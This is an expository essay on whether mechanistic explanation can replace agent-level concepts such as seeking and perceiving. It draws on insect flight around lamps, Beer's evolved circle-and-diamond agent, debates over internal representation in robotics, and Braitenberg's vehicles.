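# Can mechanistic explanation replace the concept of an agent?

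## What it would mean to eliminate agent-level concepts

Scientists describe behaviour in two ways. They say that a whole animal, person or robot seeks food, avoids a predator, perceives an obstacle or has a goal, and they also say that receptors fire, nerve cells pass on signals and muscles contract inside it. Philosophers, biologists and builders of artificial creatures disagree about whether a good enough description of the insides could replace talk of seeking and perceiving altogether. In that dispute, an agent is any whole system, living or artificial, that people describe as acting in an environment. An agent-level concept, such as *seeking* or *perceiving*, applies to the whole system in its environment.

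We might naturally say that a moth circling a lamp at night seeks the light, or that it takes the lamp for the moon and tries to steer by it. We can also describe its flight without mentioning a goal. Light reaches the receptors in the moth's eyes, nerve signals change the stroke of its wing muscles, and its body rolls until its back faces the lamp. The force from the wings keeps roughly the same direction relative to the body, so after the roll, part of the lift pulls the moth towards the lamp and its path bends into a loop.

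This account of the loop comes from *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024). They filmed insects of ten orders around lamps in the field and tracked moths and dragonflies by motion capture in a laboratory. Near the lamp, the insects flew at right angles to it with their backs tilted towards it, and rarely headed for it. Tilting the back towards light is a reflex called the dorsal light response. Under a natural sky, it helps keep an insect upright, because the sky is the brightest thing in view even at night. The experiments did not test whether lamps draw insects from far away, and species differ. Oleander hawkmoths flew over the laboratory lamps undisturbed, and *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* reports that 45 of 133 male moths of that species flew directly towards the lamp in indoor tests.

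The description "it is seeking the light" is false of many insects close to a lamp. A better agent-level description is that the moth is trying to stay upright and mistakes the lamp for the sky, so the first description's failure is no objection to agent-level description in general. The harder question is whether "trying to stay upright" explains anything that a complete account of eyes, nerves and wings does not, or whether science could do without it.

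### Persons, frogs and their parts

Philosophers of mind call the two descriptions personal and subpersonal. Daniel Dennett drew the distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), between the personal level, at which people believe, decide and remember, and the subpersonal level of brains and events in the nervous system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with a person who recognises a famous painting and the fusiform gyrus, a brain region that cognitive scientists credit with recognising faces.

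De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble (2007), in *Beyond persons*, illustrate the distinction between personal and subpersonal explanation with an example that follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. John drives to the supermarket because he wants milk and thinks he can get it there. Once we have given those reasons, there is little more to say about why he went. On the way he has a mild stroke and crashes. To explain the crash, we have to turn from his reasons to his physiology, and then perhaps to his diet or his genes. Successful behaviour also raises subpersonal questions, such as how John coordinates hand and eye well enough to drive.

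Which systems have a personal level depends on what "person" means. The Pittsburgh School, a group of philosophers, takes personal explanations to be about how rational beings ought to think and act, and subpersonal explanations to be about how the mechanisms in their heads work. If a person must be rational, reflective and responsible, then infants, animals and artificial systems have no personal level. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, however, most cognitive scientists use "person" to mean just an individual cognitive system, and will ascribe personality traits even to a rat.

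In 1994, John McDowell took a step towards the wider use with the example of a frog hunting flies. A theory of frog vision describes exchanges of information between parts of a frog. No person is involved, but those parts can still be contrasted with the whole frog, which has to find its way about and eat. McDowell therefore distinguished a "froggy" level from a "sub-froggy" one. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble extend the contrast to artificial agents that exist only in simulation, including one that Randall Beer evolved to catch falling circles and avoid diamonds. They treat the word "personal" as an accident of history and see the important difference as the one between an agent and its internal machinery, or between the agent level and the subagent level. They hold that anything produced by an adaptive evolutionary process counts as an agent, and leave open whether anything else does.

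The best-known defences of the personal level, Ryle's and Donald Davidson's, rest on rationality. On these accounts, people act for reasons, and reasons justify actions as well as causing or prompting them. Frogs and simulated circle-catchers do not act for reasons, so anyone who extends the agent level to them needs another basis for it.

### Mechanisms, reduction and interventions

A mechanistic explanation describes how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce what the system does. *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism* (Couch, 2023) gives the example of a nerve cell sending a signal. Channels in the cell membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage across the membrane changes. This change causes further channels to open and close, so the signal travels along the cell. The explanation includes only working parts, so it leaves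 out a chemical that sits in the cell and affects nothing. The order and arrangement of the parts matter as much as which parts there are, because the same ions and channels arranged differently would send no signal.

None of this requires an explanation in terms of molecules alone. Reduction here means fully explaining what a concept describes in lower-level terms while keeping the concept. Couch considers stricter versions and argues that the nerve cell satisfies none of them. One version identifies a higher-level property with a lower-level one, as chemists identify being water with being H₂O. But the whole cell does the signalling, not any single ion, and different numbers and layouts of channels might produce the same kind of signal. Another version explains the behaviour directly from the lowest level, which leaves out the contribution of the organised whole. A third matches each piece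 of the system's behaviour to a part that researchers could study separately, but what a channel does depends on the concentration of ions elsewhere in the cell. Couch grants that other notions of reduction might fare better, and he does not claim that the cell is anything more than its organised parts.

Someone can reject agent-level concepts without believing that molecules explain everything. *Biological agency* criticises agency talk in evolutionary biology, but it also rejects the equation of mechanism with molecular reductionism. Showing that a whole does things its parts cannot do is not enough to justify describing it as seeking or perceiving. A nerve cell does things its parts cannot, yet one can describe its signalling from beginning to end without saying that it wants anything.

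Researchers find out what belongs in a mechanism by intervening: they set one variable, hold fixed the others that might matter, and check whether another variable changes. If it does, the variable they set is one of its causes. Correlation alone cannot establish this, since two variables may change together because both depend on something else.

Fabian and colleagues intervened in several ways in their lamp experiments. They scored how directly an insect tilted its back towards the lamp, from −1 (directly away) to 1 (directly towards). Common darter dragonflies scored 0.84 with the lamp on and 0.17 with it off. The team also changed where the light came from. When an ultraviolet lamp shone down onto a white sheet on the ground, insects flying above the sheet turned over and crashed. When the light shone up onto a sheet stretched overhead, which glowed like a sky, insects flew beneath it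 normally.

Another manipulation separated two hypotheses that both predict circling: that the insect tilts by reflex, and that it uses the lamp as a compass, as if it were the moon. An insect using the lamp as a compass should keep it on the same side of its body. The researchers switched between two lamps while insects were circling. In 37 recordings the insect moved to the new lamp, and in 25 of those it reversed its direction of circling, which put the light on its other side. The reversals are consistent with a tilting reflex but not with a compass.

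These interventions changed the surroundings of a whole flying insect, just as a physiologist may stimulate a whole nerve cell to see how it responds. Experimental methods therefore favour neither side, and both can accept the same results about lamps, sheets and tilting backs while disagreeing about whether the moth was trying to do anything.

### Demons, weeds and idle explanations

Someone who calls for eliminating agent-level concepts may be claiming that agents do not exist, that agent-level explanations add nothing to mechanistic ones, or that science should stop using agent-level terms. Writers on both sides of the debate shift between these claims without saying so.

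The most radical claim is that agents do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* compares views of this type with the modern view of demons. People once explained strange behaviour by demonic possession, but nothing in current theories of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit, so we concluded that there are no demons. Paul Churchland and other eliminative materialists predict that beliefs and desires, as common sense conceives them, will also turn out not to exist. Saying the same of agents would mean claiming that nothing in nature seeks or avoids anything. That goes further than denying beliefs, since someone who thinks that beliefs are a myth can still think that frogs hunt flies.

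Agent-level concepts could be redundant even if agents exist. Perhaps the moth really does try to stay upright, but telling this to someone who knows how its eyes, nerves and wings interact would not further explain why it loops. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes a common attitude among scientists that talk of goals is a shortcut for a mechanistic account that is always available in principle. But Bourrat and Barron (2026) point out in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that explanations by goals can be shorter, require less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something works. Such explanations might therefore be useful even if they add no causes to the mechanistic account.

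A more modest proposal is that science should drop agent-level terms even if agents exist, just as botany does without the category of weeds. Weeds exist, but the category depends on what people want in their gardens and cuts across the natural kinds of plant. Paul Griffiths has argued similarly that psychology should not class automatic reactions such as fear with more reflective states such as jealousy, because they almost certainly depend on very different mechanisms. Much of the resistance to agency in biology is of this sort. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used to talk about human behaviour, and that applying it to all of biology risks attributing hidden self-awareness to every living thing. This objection concerns how widely the concept is applied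 and does not count against human agency.

Anyone who denies that agents exist must also say that explanations that cite them add no truths. The reverse does not follow, because a redundant explanation may cite something real. Scientists may also have good reason to keep a redundant explanation because it is short. A concept that a science does not use can still refer to something real and explain things. Botany ignores weeds, but weeds are real, and "it was a weed" explains why the gardener pulled the plant up.

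Reduction differs from all three claims because it keeps the concept and translates it into lower-level terms. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they corrected much of what people had believed about light, but nobody concluded that light didn't exist. A reductionist about seeking would likewise say that moths do seek things, and that seeking consists in a certain pattern of causes. The claim of redundancy doesn't guarantee such a translation, because an explanation by demons is also redundant and no theory of the nervous system translates it. In 1960, W.V.O. Quine doubted that explaining mental states as bodily states really differed from repudiating them. The usual reply is that it depends on whether anything in the new theory comes close enough to filling the role that the old concept described.

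For the moth, the answer depends on what "trying" requires. If it requires awareness of an aim, the dorsal light response does not come close to qualifying, and the concept is eliminated, as the demon was. If trying is only a tendency to restore a certain state when conditions disturb it, the reflex may be what the moth's trying consists in, and the same findings about eyes and wings would support reducing the concept instead of eliminating it.

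Another view treats agency as a useful fiction. It holds that there are no agents, strictly speaking, but that scientists should go on talking as if there were because this helps them predict behaviour. Eliminating the concept of a weed would do the opposite, since scientists would stop talking about weeds while accepting that they exist. Some readers place Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, near the useful-fiction view.

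The eliminativism that de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble oppose is mainly the recommendation to discard agent-level concepts, usually on the ground that mechanistic explanation makes them unnecessary. They do not always distinguish discarding these concepts from reducing them, and write of agent-level talk being "reduced to, or replaced by" computational talk as though the same argument would rebut both.

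### Tinbergen's four questions

Both sides also appeal to a scheme from the study of animal behaviour. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions that a biologist can ask about any trait. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, arranges them in pairs. Mechanism and development are proximate questions, about how the trait works and how it forms in an individual. Evolutionary history and function are evolutionary questions, about where the trait came from and how variations in it affected survival and reproduction. Applied to the moth's habit of turning its back to the light, they look like this:

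| Question | What it asks | The dorsal light response |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How does the trait work? | Light on the eyes leads to a roll of the body that turns the back towards the brightest region. |
| Development | How does it form in an individual? | Some process builds the reflex as the larva becomes a flying adult; films of adult moths cannot identify it. |
| Evolutionary history | Where did it come from? | Most flying insects have some form of the reflex, which suggests an early origin. |
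| Function | How did it affect survival and reproduction? | Under a natural sky it keeps the insect upright, so insects that had it presumably flew better. |

Explanations that answer different questions do not compete. For example, a moth's reflex explains how it came to loop around a lamp, and the history of moths flying under open skies explains why they have a reflex that lamps can disrupt.

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble take this as a reason to resist the claim that only mechanistic questions are legitimate. Functional answers explain why an animal does something, and in their view "how" questions would be of little use without "why" questions. They add that Tinbergen defended questions about function mainly by their results and offered no argument against someone who might one day want to abolish such questions, so they aim to supply one.

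Their opponents can accept all four questions and reach a different conclusion. *Biological agency* attributes the apparent purposes of organisms to natural selection in past populations, which answers the question of function without giving the individual organism any aim. Nesse also warns that "why" questions can wrongly suggest purpose in nature. Tinbergen asked about the functions of organs and cells, which are not agents, and de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble concede that his division is not quite the same as theirs. The word "function" also has more than one meaning. In Couch's account of mechanisms, it means only what a thing does within a system, with no reference to selection. The four questions show that biologists want to know more than a description of mechanism can tell them, but leave open whether the rest requires the concept of an agent.

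Eliminativists argue that once scientists know the causal relations between a system's internal parts and its environment, concepts such as seeking, perceiving and having a goal explain nothing further and should be abandoned. Their opponents argue that scientists can understand those causal relations only once they understand what in the environment is relevant to the agent, so the mechanistic explanation relies on the concepts it was supposed to replace.

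## The test case of an artificial agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

We don't know all the causal relations between a living animal's internal parts and its environment, so it is hard to say what "seeking" or "avoiding" would still explain if we did. A simulated agent is easier to study because its designer has the equations for everything that happens to it. Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), worked out in detail how one such agent catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble used his study as their main example and argued that we can understand the study only if we take seriously the ordinary description of an agent that distinguishes diamonds from circles.

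Beer wanted an example of "minimally cognitive behaviour", the simplest behaviour that raises interesting questions about cognition. He chose categorical perception, the sorting of continuous signals into distinct classes. People do this when they hear a smoothly varying range of speech sounds as either one consonant or another. Beer compared idealised agents like this one to the frictionless planes of early physics, which helped physicists understand motion although no real plane is frictionless. He did not offer the agent as a serious model of how any animal perceives categories.

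### The body, the eye and the network

The agent is a disc 30 units across at the bottom of a flat world, and it can move only left and right. Objects fall straight down at 3 units per unit of time, starting up to 50 units to either side of the agent. The circles are 30 units across. The diamonds are squares with 30-unit sides standing on one corner, so they are about 42.4 units wide.

Seven rays fan out from the body over an angle of 30 degrees and serve as the agent's eye. When an object crosses a ray, a sensory neuron receives an input. This input grows from zero at the ray's full length to a maximum when the object touches the body. The network therefore receives seven numbers that depend on distance, and no label identifying an object as a circle or a diamond.

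There are fourteen neurons. The seven sensory neurons all send signals to five interneurons, which also send signals to one another and to two motor neurons. The left half of the network mirrors the right. Each neuron follows the equation of a continuous-time recurrent neural network, which is "recurrent" because signals can travel in loops:

τᵢ · dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

The symbols mean the following:

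- sᵢ is the state of neuron i, a number loosely comparable to the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, and dsᵢ/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- τᵢ is the neuron's time constant. The larger it is, the more slowly the neuron responds.
- wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. A positive connection excites neuron i and a negative one inhibits it.
- θⱼ is the bias of neuron j, which sets how easily it becomes active.
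- gⱼ is its gain, which sets how steeply its output rises with its state. The sensory neurons share one gain, and all the other neurons have a gain of 1.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which is the output of neuron j.
- Σⱼ adds up the weighted outputs of all the neurons that send signals to neuron i.
- Iᵢ is the input from outside the network. Only the sensory neurons have one.

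A computer solves this equation in small time steps. *Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (2018), a later study with the same agent design, uses steps of 0.1 units of time. Suppose an interneuron has a state of 0.5 and a time constant of 2, and receives signals from two neurons. The first is a sensory neuron with state 1, bias −0.5 and gain 2. Its output is σ(2 × 0.5) = σ(1), or about 0.731, and a connection of strength 3 multiplies this to give 2.193. The second is an interneuron with state 0.2, bias −1.2 and gain 1. Its output is σ(−1), or about 0.269, and a connection of strength −2 multiplies this to give −0.538.

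The two signals add up to 1.655. Subtracting the neuron's own state of 0.5 leaves 1.155, and dividing by the time constant gives a rate of change of 0.578. Over a step of 0.1, the state rises by about 0.058, from 0.5 to 0.558. If the incoming signals never changed, the state would end up at 1.655, but in one step it covers only a twentieth of the distance. This slowness strongly affects how the agent behaves.

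The two motor neurons push in opposite directions. The agent's sideways speed is 5 times the difference between their outputs, so it stays still when the outputs are equal. Sixteen equations describe the whole system: fourteen for the neurons, one for the object's sideways position relative to the agent, and one for the object's height.

### How the network evolved

Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to find the connection strengths, biases, time constants and gain. The algorithm varied a population of candidate networks and kept changes that improved their scores. Each network was tested on 24 trials, with starting positions spread evenly across the range.

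Only the agent's distance from the object at the end of the fall affected the score. With this distance scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score for a circle was 1 minus the distance, and the score for a diamond was the distance itself. An agent that finished 0.1 from the object's centre would therefore score 0.9 for a circle and 0.1 for a diamond. The total score was the average over the 24 trials. This measure did not reward any particular way of moving, any particular pattern of network activity, or responding to shape as such. Because every diamond in these trials was wider than every circle, an agent could score perfectly by responding to width alone.

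Beer ran the circle-and-diamond experiment fourteen times with minor variations, and seven runs produced agents that averaged above 90%. He analysed the best agent. After 80 generations, it scored 99.83% on the 24 trials and 97.08% on 10,000 new trials with random starting positions. It was a little better at avoiding diamonds than at catching circles. Most of its errors with circles occurred in two ranges of starting positions between those used during evolution.

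A diamond that starts exactly above the agent always lands on it because the two halves of the network receive identical inputs. The two motor neurons therefore have equal outputs, and the agent cannot move. Diamonds that start very slightly off centre can cause the same error.

### What the agent does as an object falls

The agent first centres the object in its field of view. It then moves from side to side beneath the object, a behaviour that Beer calls active scanning. Under a circle, these swings get smaller until the agent comes to rest below it. Under a diamond, the agent moves in much the same way until the second change of direction. At that point, instead of turning back towards the object as it would with a circle, it pauses and then moves further away.

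Early in a fall, a circle and a diamond produce very similar patterns on the seven rays, so they would be hard to tell apart from a single snapshot. Beer thinks scanning probably accentuates the small differences between the patterns.

He then held objects still at various heights. With an object at a height of 175 or 200 units, the agent centred it. Between 100 and 150 it scanned, and it scanned diamonds faster than circles. At 75 it centred circles and avoided diamonds, as it does in a normal trial, but at 50 it centred diamonds and avoided circles. That reversal causes no trouble in a normal trial, because by the time an object is so close, the agent has already centred a circle or moved away from a diamond. The network's response to each shape therefore varies with height, and the correct responses depend on the object falling and the agent moving in the usual way.

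To find out when the agent "decides", Beer replaced a circle with a diamond, or the reverse, partway through the fall. If the agent had settled on a response by then, the swap should have made no difference. But the effect of a swap rose and fell several times during a trial. The agent was uncommitted while it first centred a circle, largely committed to catching it during the first scan, and uncommitted again in the middle of later scans. Its response to a diamond became fairly stable only around the pause, when it was already moving away. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to speak of a decision that comes before the movement.

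### Width matters more than shape

Beer blended the outlines of the circle and the diamond to make a series of intermediate shapes, labeled by a parameter α that runs from 0 for the circle to 1 for the diamond. During evolution, the agent had met only the circle and the diamond. If it perceived categories, its responses should change abruptly somewhere in the series, and it should respond more differently to two shapes on opposite sides of that boundary than to two equally different shapes on the same side. Both happened at about α = 0.3. The agent generally caught objects below that value and avoided those above it. But near α = 0.85, where the objects are almost diamonds, it unexpectedly caught many of them.

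The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two differ only in the diamond's four corners. The top corner is out of the agent's view. Beer tested all eight combinations of the other three and found that one side corner was enough to make the agent avoid an object. The bottom corner, which points at the agent, made very little difference. These results suggested that the agent was responding to width.

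He checked this by varying the width of horizontal lines, wedges, ellipses, diamonds and blended shapes between 30 and 42.4 units. The agent responded in the same pattern to all of them, with a boundary at an average width of 33.1 units. The boundary shifted a little with the kind of object, so the agent was also somewhat sensitive to how far an object stuck out towards it.

"Circle" and "diamond" correctly name the objects in the original task, but they do not name the feature that the agent responds to. It catches a sufficiently narrow diamond and avoids an ellipse of, say, 36 units. "Narrow" and "wide" describe its behaviour better, although they do not fit perfectly either. Beer later extended the test to much wider diamonds, and the agent began to catch some of them:

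| Width of the object | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 30 to about 33 | Usually catches it |
| About 33 to just under 40 | Usually avoids it |
| Around 40 | Catches it fairly often |
| 42.4, the diamond used in evolution | Nearly always avoids it |
| About 47.7 to 54.5 | Catches it more often again |
| About 54.5 to 59 | Usually avoids it |
| Above about 59 | Catches it more and more often as width increases |

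Beer studied the agent and the falling object as a single system, which let him predict the last two ranges of catching before he tested for them.

### The agent and the object as one system

Sixteen changing quantities are too many to draw, so Beer plotted three that turned out to be informative: the object's height, its sideways position relative to the agent, and the output of interneuron 9. Each of the 24 trials then appears as a curve. The curves form two bundles, depending mainly on which side the object starts, and the bundles wind around each other as the agent scans. When the agent catches circles, the bundles cross three times, then meet at the midline and stay there instead of crossing a fourth time.

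As the object gets wider, the bundles unwind and bend earlier in the fall. More and more curves miss the final meeting, and the agent avoids the object. But at about α = 0.8, the bundles begin to meet at their third crossing, which explains the puzzling catches of near-diamonds. Beer reasoned that still wider objects should make the bundles meet at the second crossing and then at the first. This would produce two more ranges of widths at which the agent catches objects, and the tests with wide diamonds found both.

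This description is good enough to make predictions, but it does not explain why the bundles have this form. To find out why, Beer considered the agent and its environment separately. For each point in the agent's field of view, he calculated how fast the agent would eventually move sideways if an object stayed there forever, and he combined the results into a map. In some regions the agent's movement would bring the object towards the centre, and in others it would take the object further away. Around the midline is a region where the agent would stop. In a few places the outcome depends on the network's starting state.

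In a real trial the agent's motion never quite matches this map, because its neurons respond slowly and the object keeps falling. When the agent is in a region of the map where it turns towards the object, it overshoots into a region where it turns back, then overshoots again, which produces the scanning. Beer calls this lag "neuronal inertia". When he reduced it by shortening the interneurons' time constants, the agent became much worse at distinguishing the objects.

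A circle eventually enters the stopping region when too little inertia remains to carry it back out, so the agent stays beneath it. For a diamond, the regions of avoidance around the midline are larger and reach higher, and they push the agent away first. Their size depends on the object's width because their edges lie where the object starts or stops touching a ray. For a diamond of width w, the top of the stopping region is at a height of m₆ × w/2, where m₆ is the slope of the sixth ray. It is therefore about 1.4 times as high for a diamond 42.4 units wide as for one 30 units wide.

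Beer used the same formula to work out the widths at which the extra ranges of catching should begin. At a width of 30, the fourth crossing of the midline occurs about 13.6 units below the top of the stopping region. He calculated the widths at which the third, second and first crossings would occur at that same depth, and these were close to the widths at which the agent started catching objects again.

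The agent's occasional errors have a similar explanation. When it wrongly avoids a circle, its first scan comes slightly late, so the object passes through enough of an avoidance region to be carried out of the stopping region.

### What the neurons contribute

Finally, Beer traced the map back to individual neurons. Of the five interneurons, numbered 8 to 12, the middle one, number 10, does little. Removing it reduced performance with diamonds only from 99.38% to 99.18%, though performance with circles fell from 95.08% to 88.77%.

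The other four form two mirror-image pairs. Interneurons 8 and 12 respond mainly to objects on their own side, and 9 and 11 respond mainly to objects on the opposite side. Each inhibits the motor neuron on its own side and excites the other, which moves the agent away from that side. When an object covers the middle five rays or all seven, the sensory neurons inhibit these interneurons more than they excite them. All four become quiet and the agent stops, which explains the stopping region in the map.

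Interneuron 9 drives the agent's scans from left to right. During the last such scan before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active and inhibits interneuron 9, which ends the scan early. If this is why the agent stops under a circle, blocking the connection from 12 to 9 at that moment should make the agent overshoot. Beer blocked the connection just as the circle entered the stopping region. Interneuron 9 stayed active longer, and the agent moved past the circle and avoided it, much as it avoids a diamond but one scan later.

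He found no neuron that detects circles or corners and no combination of interneurons that stands for width. He doubted that "representation" was the right word for what the interneurons do.

These findings concern a single agent. Beer pointed out that he had not yet compared it with other successful agents, though he and his colleagues had made such comparisons for simulated neural circuits that control walking. Agents that perform the task equally well might work differently.

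### Later agents of the same kind

Other researchers kept Beer's design and changed either the neurons or the task. *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017) replaced the smoothly varying neurons with ones that send separate pulses, as most real nerve cells do, and evolved agents to distinguish circles from lines. The study then mapped which neurons influenced which others during behaviour, and the patterns grouped according to the task. In *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, a single network caught circles, avoided lines and balanced a pole attached to the agent's body. A neuron's contribution can therefore depend on what the agent is doing.

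In Beer's original task the object is nearly always in view, so the agent needs little memory. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) made memory more important. Blocks of different sizes moved sideways as they fell, and three of the eight possible sensor readings did not reveal the kind of block. Contrary to Beer, the paper argues that internal representations emerge as such agents evolve, and it proposes a way to measure them using information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (2018) used a similar task to compare how representations are distributed in three kinds of network capable of memory.

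Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that had to learn from their mistakes. One smell signalled edible food and another inedible food, and the agent had to open its mouth only for the edible kind. The smells sometimes swapped meanings without warning. Three neurons were enough to solve the problem. At the end of each smell and each reward or punishment, the network's state fell into one of a few clusters. Although the network changed smoothly, the agent's movement between these clusters could be described as a finite state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states according to its latest input.

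Beer and Paul Williams (2015) had their agents compare the sizes of two falling objects. The agent stayed still while the first object fell, then had to catch or avoid the second depending on whether it was larger or smaller than the first. The agent thus had to retain something about the first object's size after that object had gone.

Beer and Williams analysed the same agent in two ways. They used information theory to follow how information about the two sizes spread through the network over time and combined into a choice. They also used the methods of the 2003 study, holding the sensory input fixed at successive moments and calculating where the network's state would settle. Early in the second fall, the state could settle in only one place. Later it could settle in two, and trials that ended in a catch separated from those that ended in avoidance. Beer and Williams regarded the two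 analyses as complementary descriptions of one system.

In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer compares the two mathematical theories to lenses for examining any system. He thinks researchers should ask what each theory explains and how those explanations are related, rather than which approach to cognition is right.

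## The case for elimination from artificial life and cognitive science

Beer's agent caught circles although no neuron in it detected them. Researchers in robotics and artificial life, the study of life through artificial systems, took results like this as evidence against the account of intelligent behaviour in classical artificial intelligence. On that account, an agent uses its senses to update an internal model of the world, uses the model to make a plan, and carries out the plan. This is a form of representationalism, the view that internal states that stand for features of the world explain an agent's behaviour. People who reject internal models can still say that a robot seeks or avoids things, but they can easily end up rejecting the concept of an agent too.

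### Robots without internal models

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, attacked the classical account in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He objected to dividing a robot's control system into separate modules for perception, planning and action. He built his robots in layers instead, each of which produced a complete behaviour. In one robot, the lowest layer turned sonar readings directly into movements away from obstacles. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The layers shared no central map. Brooks argued that a robot does not need a stored model of its surroundings if it can keep sensing them.

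Someone still had to design the layers. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* (1993), argued that designing control systems by hand would become prohibitively difficult as robots dealt with their surroundings in more sophisticated ways. They used artificial evolution instead, which need not produce modules that a programmer would recognise. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble cite this work as a case in which researchers completely described an evolved network in simple mechanistic terms. Given that description, one would have to conclude that the network had no internal representations.

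Inman Harvey (1992), in *Untimed and Misrepresented*, argued that people who find representations in neural networks often don't make clear what they mean by the term. He wanted them to fill in the formula "P is used by Q to represent R to S". This is easy for an ordinary computer program. A programmer (Q) uses a variable called pop_size (P) to represent the size of a population (R) to herself and other users (S), and the link between sign and meaning is a convention.

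A neural network has no such users inside it. An observer can divide the network into modules and treat the signals between them as messages, with one module as Q and another as S. But an observer can usually divide a network in many ways, and each division implies a different account of what represents what to whom. In Beer's agent, for example, we could separate the sensory neurons from the interneurons, or the left half from the right. Harvey concluded that saying a network contains representations is only shorthand for proposing one of these divisions.

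Harvey also doubted that brains divide neatly into modules that pass information to one another in sequence. In primates, the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex, receives more nerve fibres from the cortex than from the eye. Harvey used the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between problems that we can solve by breaking them into parts and problems that only the simultaneous action of many processes can solve. For the second kind, the simplest description of how the processes interact is the interaction itself. Harvey saw no reason to rule out in advance that parts of the brain work this way. He therefore denied that representations are needed, although he allowed that experiments might show them to be useful in some cases.

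Harvey's standard is strict because it models all representation on language and its conventions. The 2012 study of block-catching agents used a looser standard, which did not require anyone to use or read the signals. Harvey invited people with other criteria to state them. Whether an evolved network contains representations depends partly on which criteria we accept.

### From no representations to no agent

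Beer's own doubts went in the same direction. In a sentence that de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble quote, he wrote that explanations like his raise questions about "the very necessity of notions of representation and computation" when we theorise about cognition. They think that he and others then went further and concluded that we do not need agent-level descriptions either. They reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

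1. To know, perceive or aim at something is to have internal representations of it.
2. The complete explanation of the agent's behaviour describes its nervous system, body and environment together, and mentions no internal representations.
3. The explanation therefore contains nothing that corresponds to knowing, perceiving or aiming, and we can stop using these concepts.

The conclusion depends on the first premise, which representationalists accept but their critics had good reason to question. If we are sure that a robot is seeking something and we find no representations inside it, we can equally conclude that seeking does not require representations.

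Most of the roboticists did not draw the eliminativist conclusion. Brooks wanted his robots to have some purpose in the world. Harvey attributed cognition to "the conjunction of an organism and the world that it inhabits" and thought it a mistake to treat it as something the brain does. This moves cognition out of the head without eliminating it. He said that he was assuming this view, not arguing for it. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble read Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, two biologists who influenced artificial life, as likewise wanting a different kind of agent-level explanation, not an end to such explanations.

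The evidence suggests that Beer came close to eliminativism about agents but did not clearly adopt it. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble say that he dispensed first with internal representations of circles and diamonds, then with the properties of being a circle or a diamond, and finally with agent-level talk. They also point out that he quotes eliminativist philosophers with approval. But in the sentence quoted above, he asks only about representation and computation, and he does not answer the question. He also continued to describe his agent as catching, avoiding and scanning. He denied that a decision comes before the movement, but not that the agent makes decisions.

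Eliminativists have a better argument that doesn't need the first premise. Beer's equations determine what the agent does with an object of any width, including the very wide diamonds that it catches. The agent-level description "it avoids diamonds" gives the wrong prediction for those. If the mechanistic account does at least as well as the agent-level one everywhere, and better where they disagree, the agent-level account may be just a convenient summary.

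### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described some machines that illustrate this argument in *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984). The simplest has one heat sensor, one motor and a wire between them. The warmer the sensor, the faster the motor runs. The vehicle speeds up in warm places and slows down in cool ones, and someone watching might say that it dislikes heat.

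The next vehicle has two light sensors at the front, one on the left and one on the right, and two motors, each driving the wheel on its own side. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the same side, and more light on the sensor makes that motor run faster. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor is closer to it and receives more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swerves right, away from the lamp.

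If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart and move at 6 and 4 centimetres per second, the vehicle turns at (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. As it moves away from the lamp, both sensors receive less light and it slows down, so it seems to run from the light and calm down in the dark.

In the second vehicle, the wires are crossed, so the left sensor drives the right motor and the right sensor drives the left. With the lamp in the same place, the right wheel moves at 6 centimetres per second and the left at 4, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp at the same rate as the first turned away. The closer it gets, the faster both wheels turn, until it hits the lamp at speed. Braitenberg called the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive.

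In two further vehicles, the motors run by themselves and light slows them down. These are the four possible arrangements:

| Wires | Effect of light on the motor | Behaviour with a lamp ahead on the left | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed | Speeds it up | Turns right, away from the lamp, then slows down | Afraid |
| Crossed | Speeds it up | Turns left, towards the lamp, and hits it at speed | Aggressive |
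| Uncrossed | Slows it down | Turns left, towards the lamp, and comes to rest facing it | Loving |
| Crossed | Slows it down | Moves slowly near the lamp, turns right and speeds away | Exploring |

Observers use these words because they see only the movements, which resemble those by which we recognise fear and aggression in animals, such as keeping a distance or charging. Braitenberg thought we tend to overestimate how complicated a mechanism is when we have to infer it from behaviour. Inventing a machine that behaves in a certain way is much easier than watching one and working out what is inside it.

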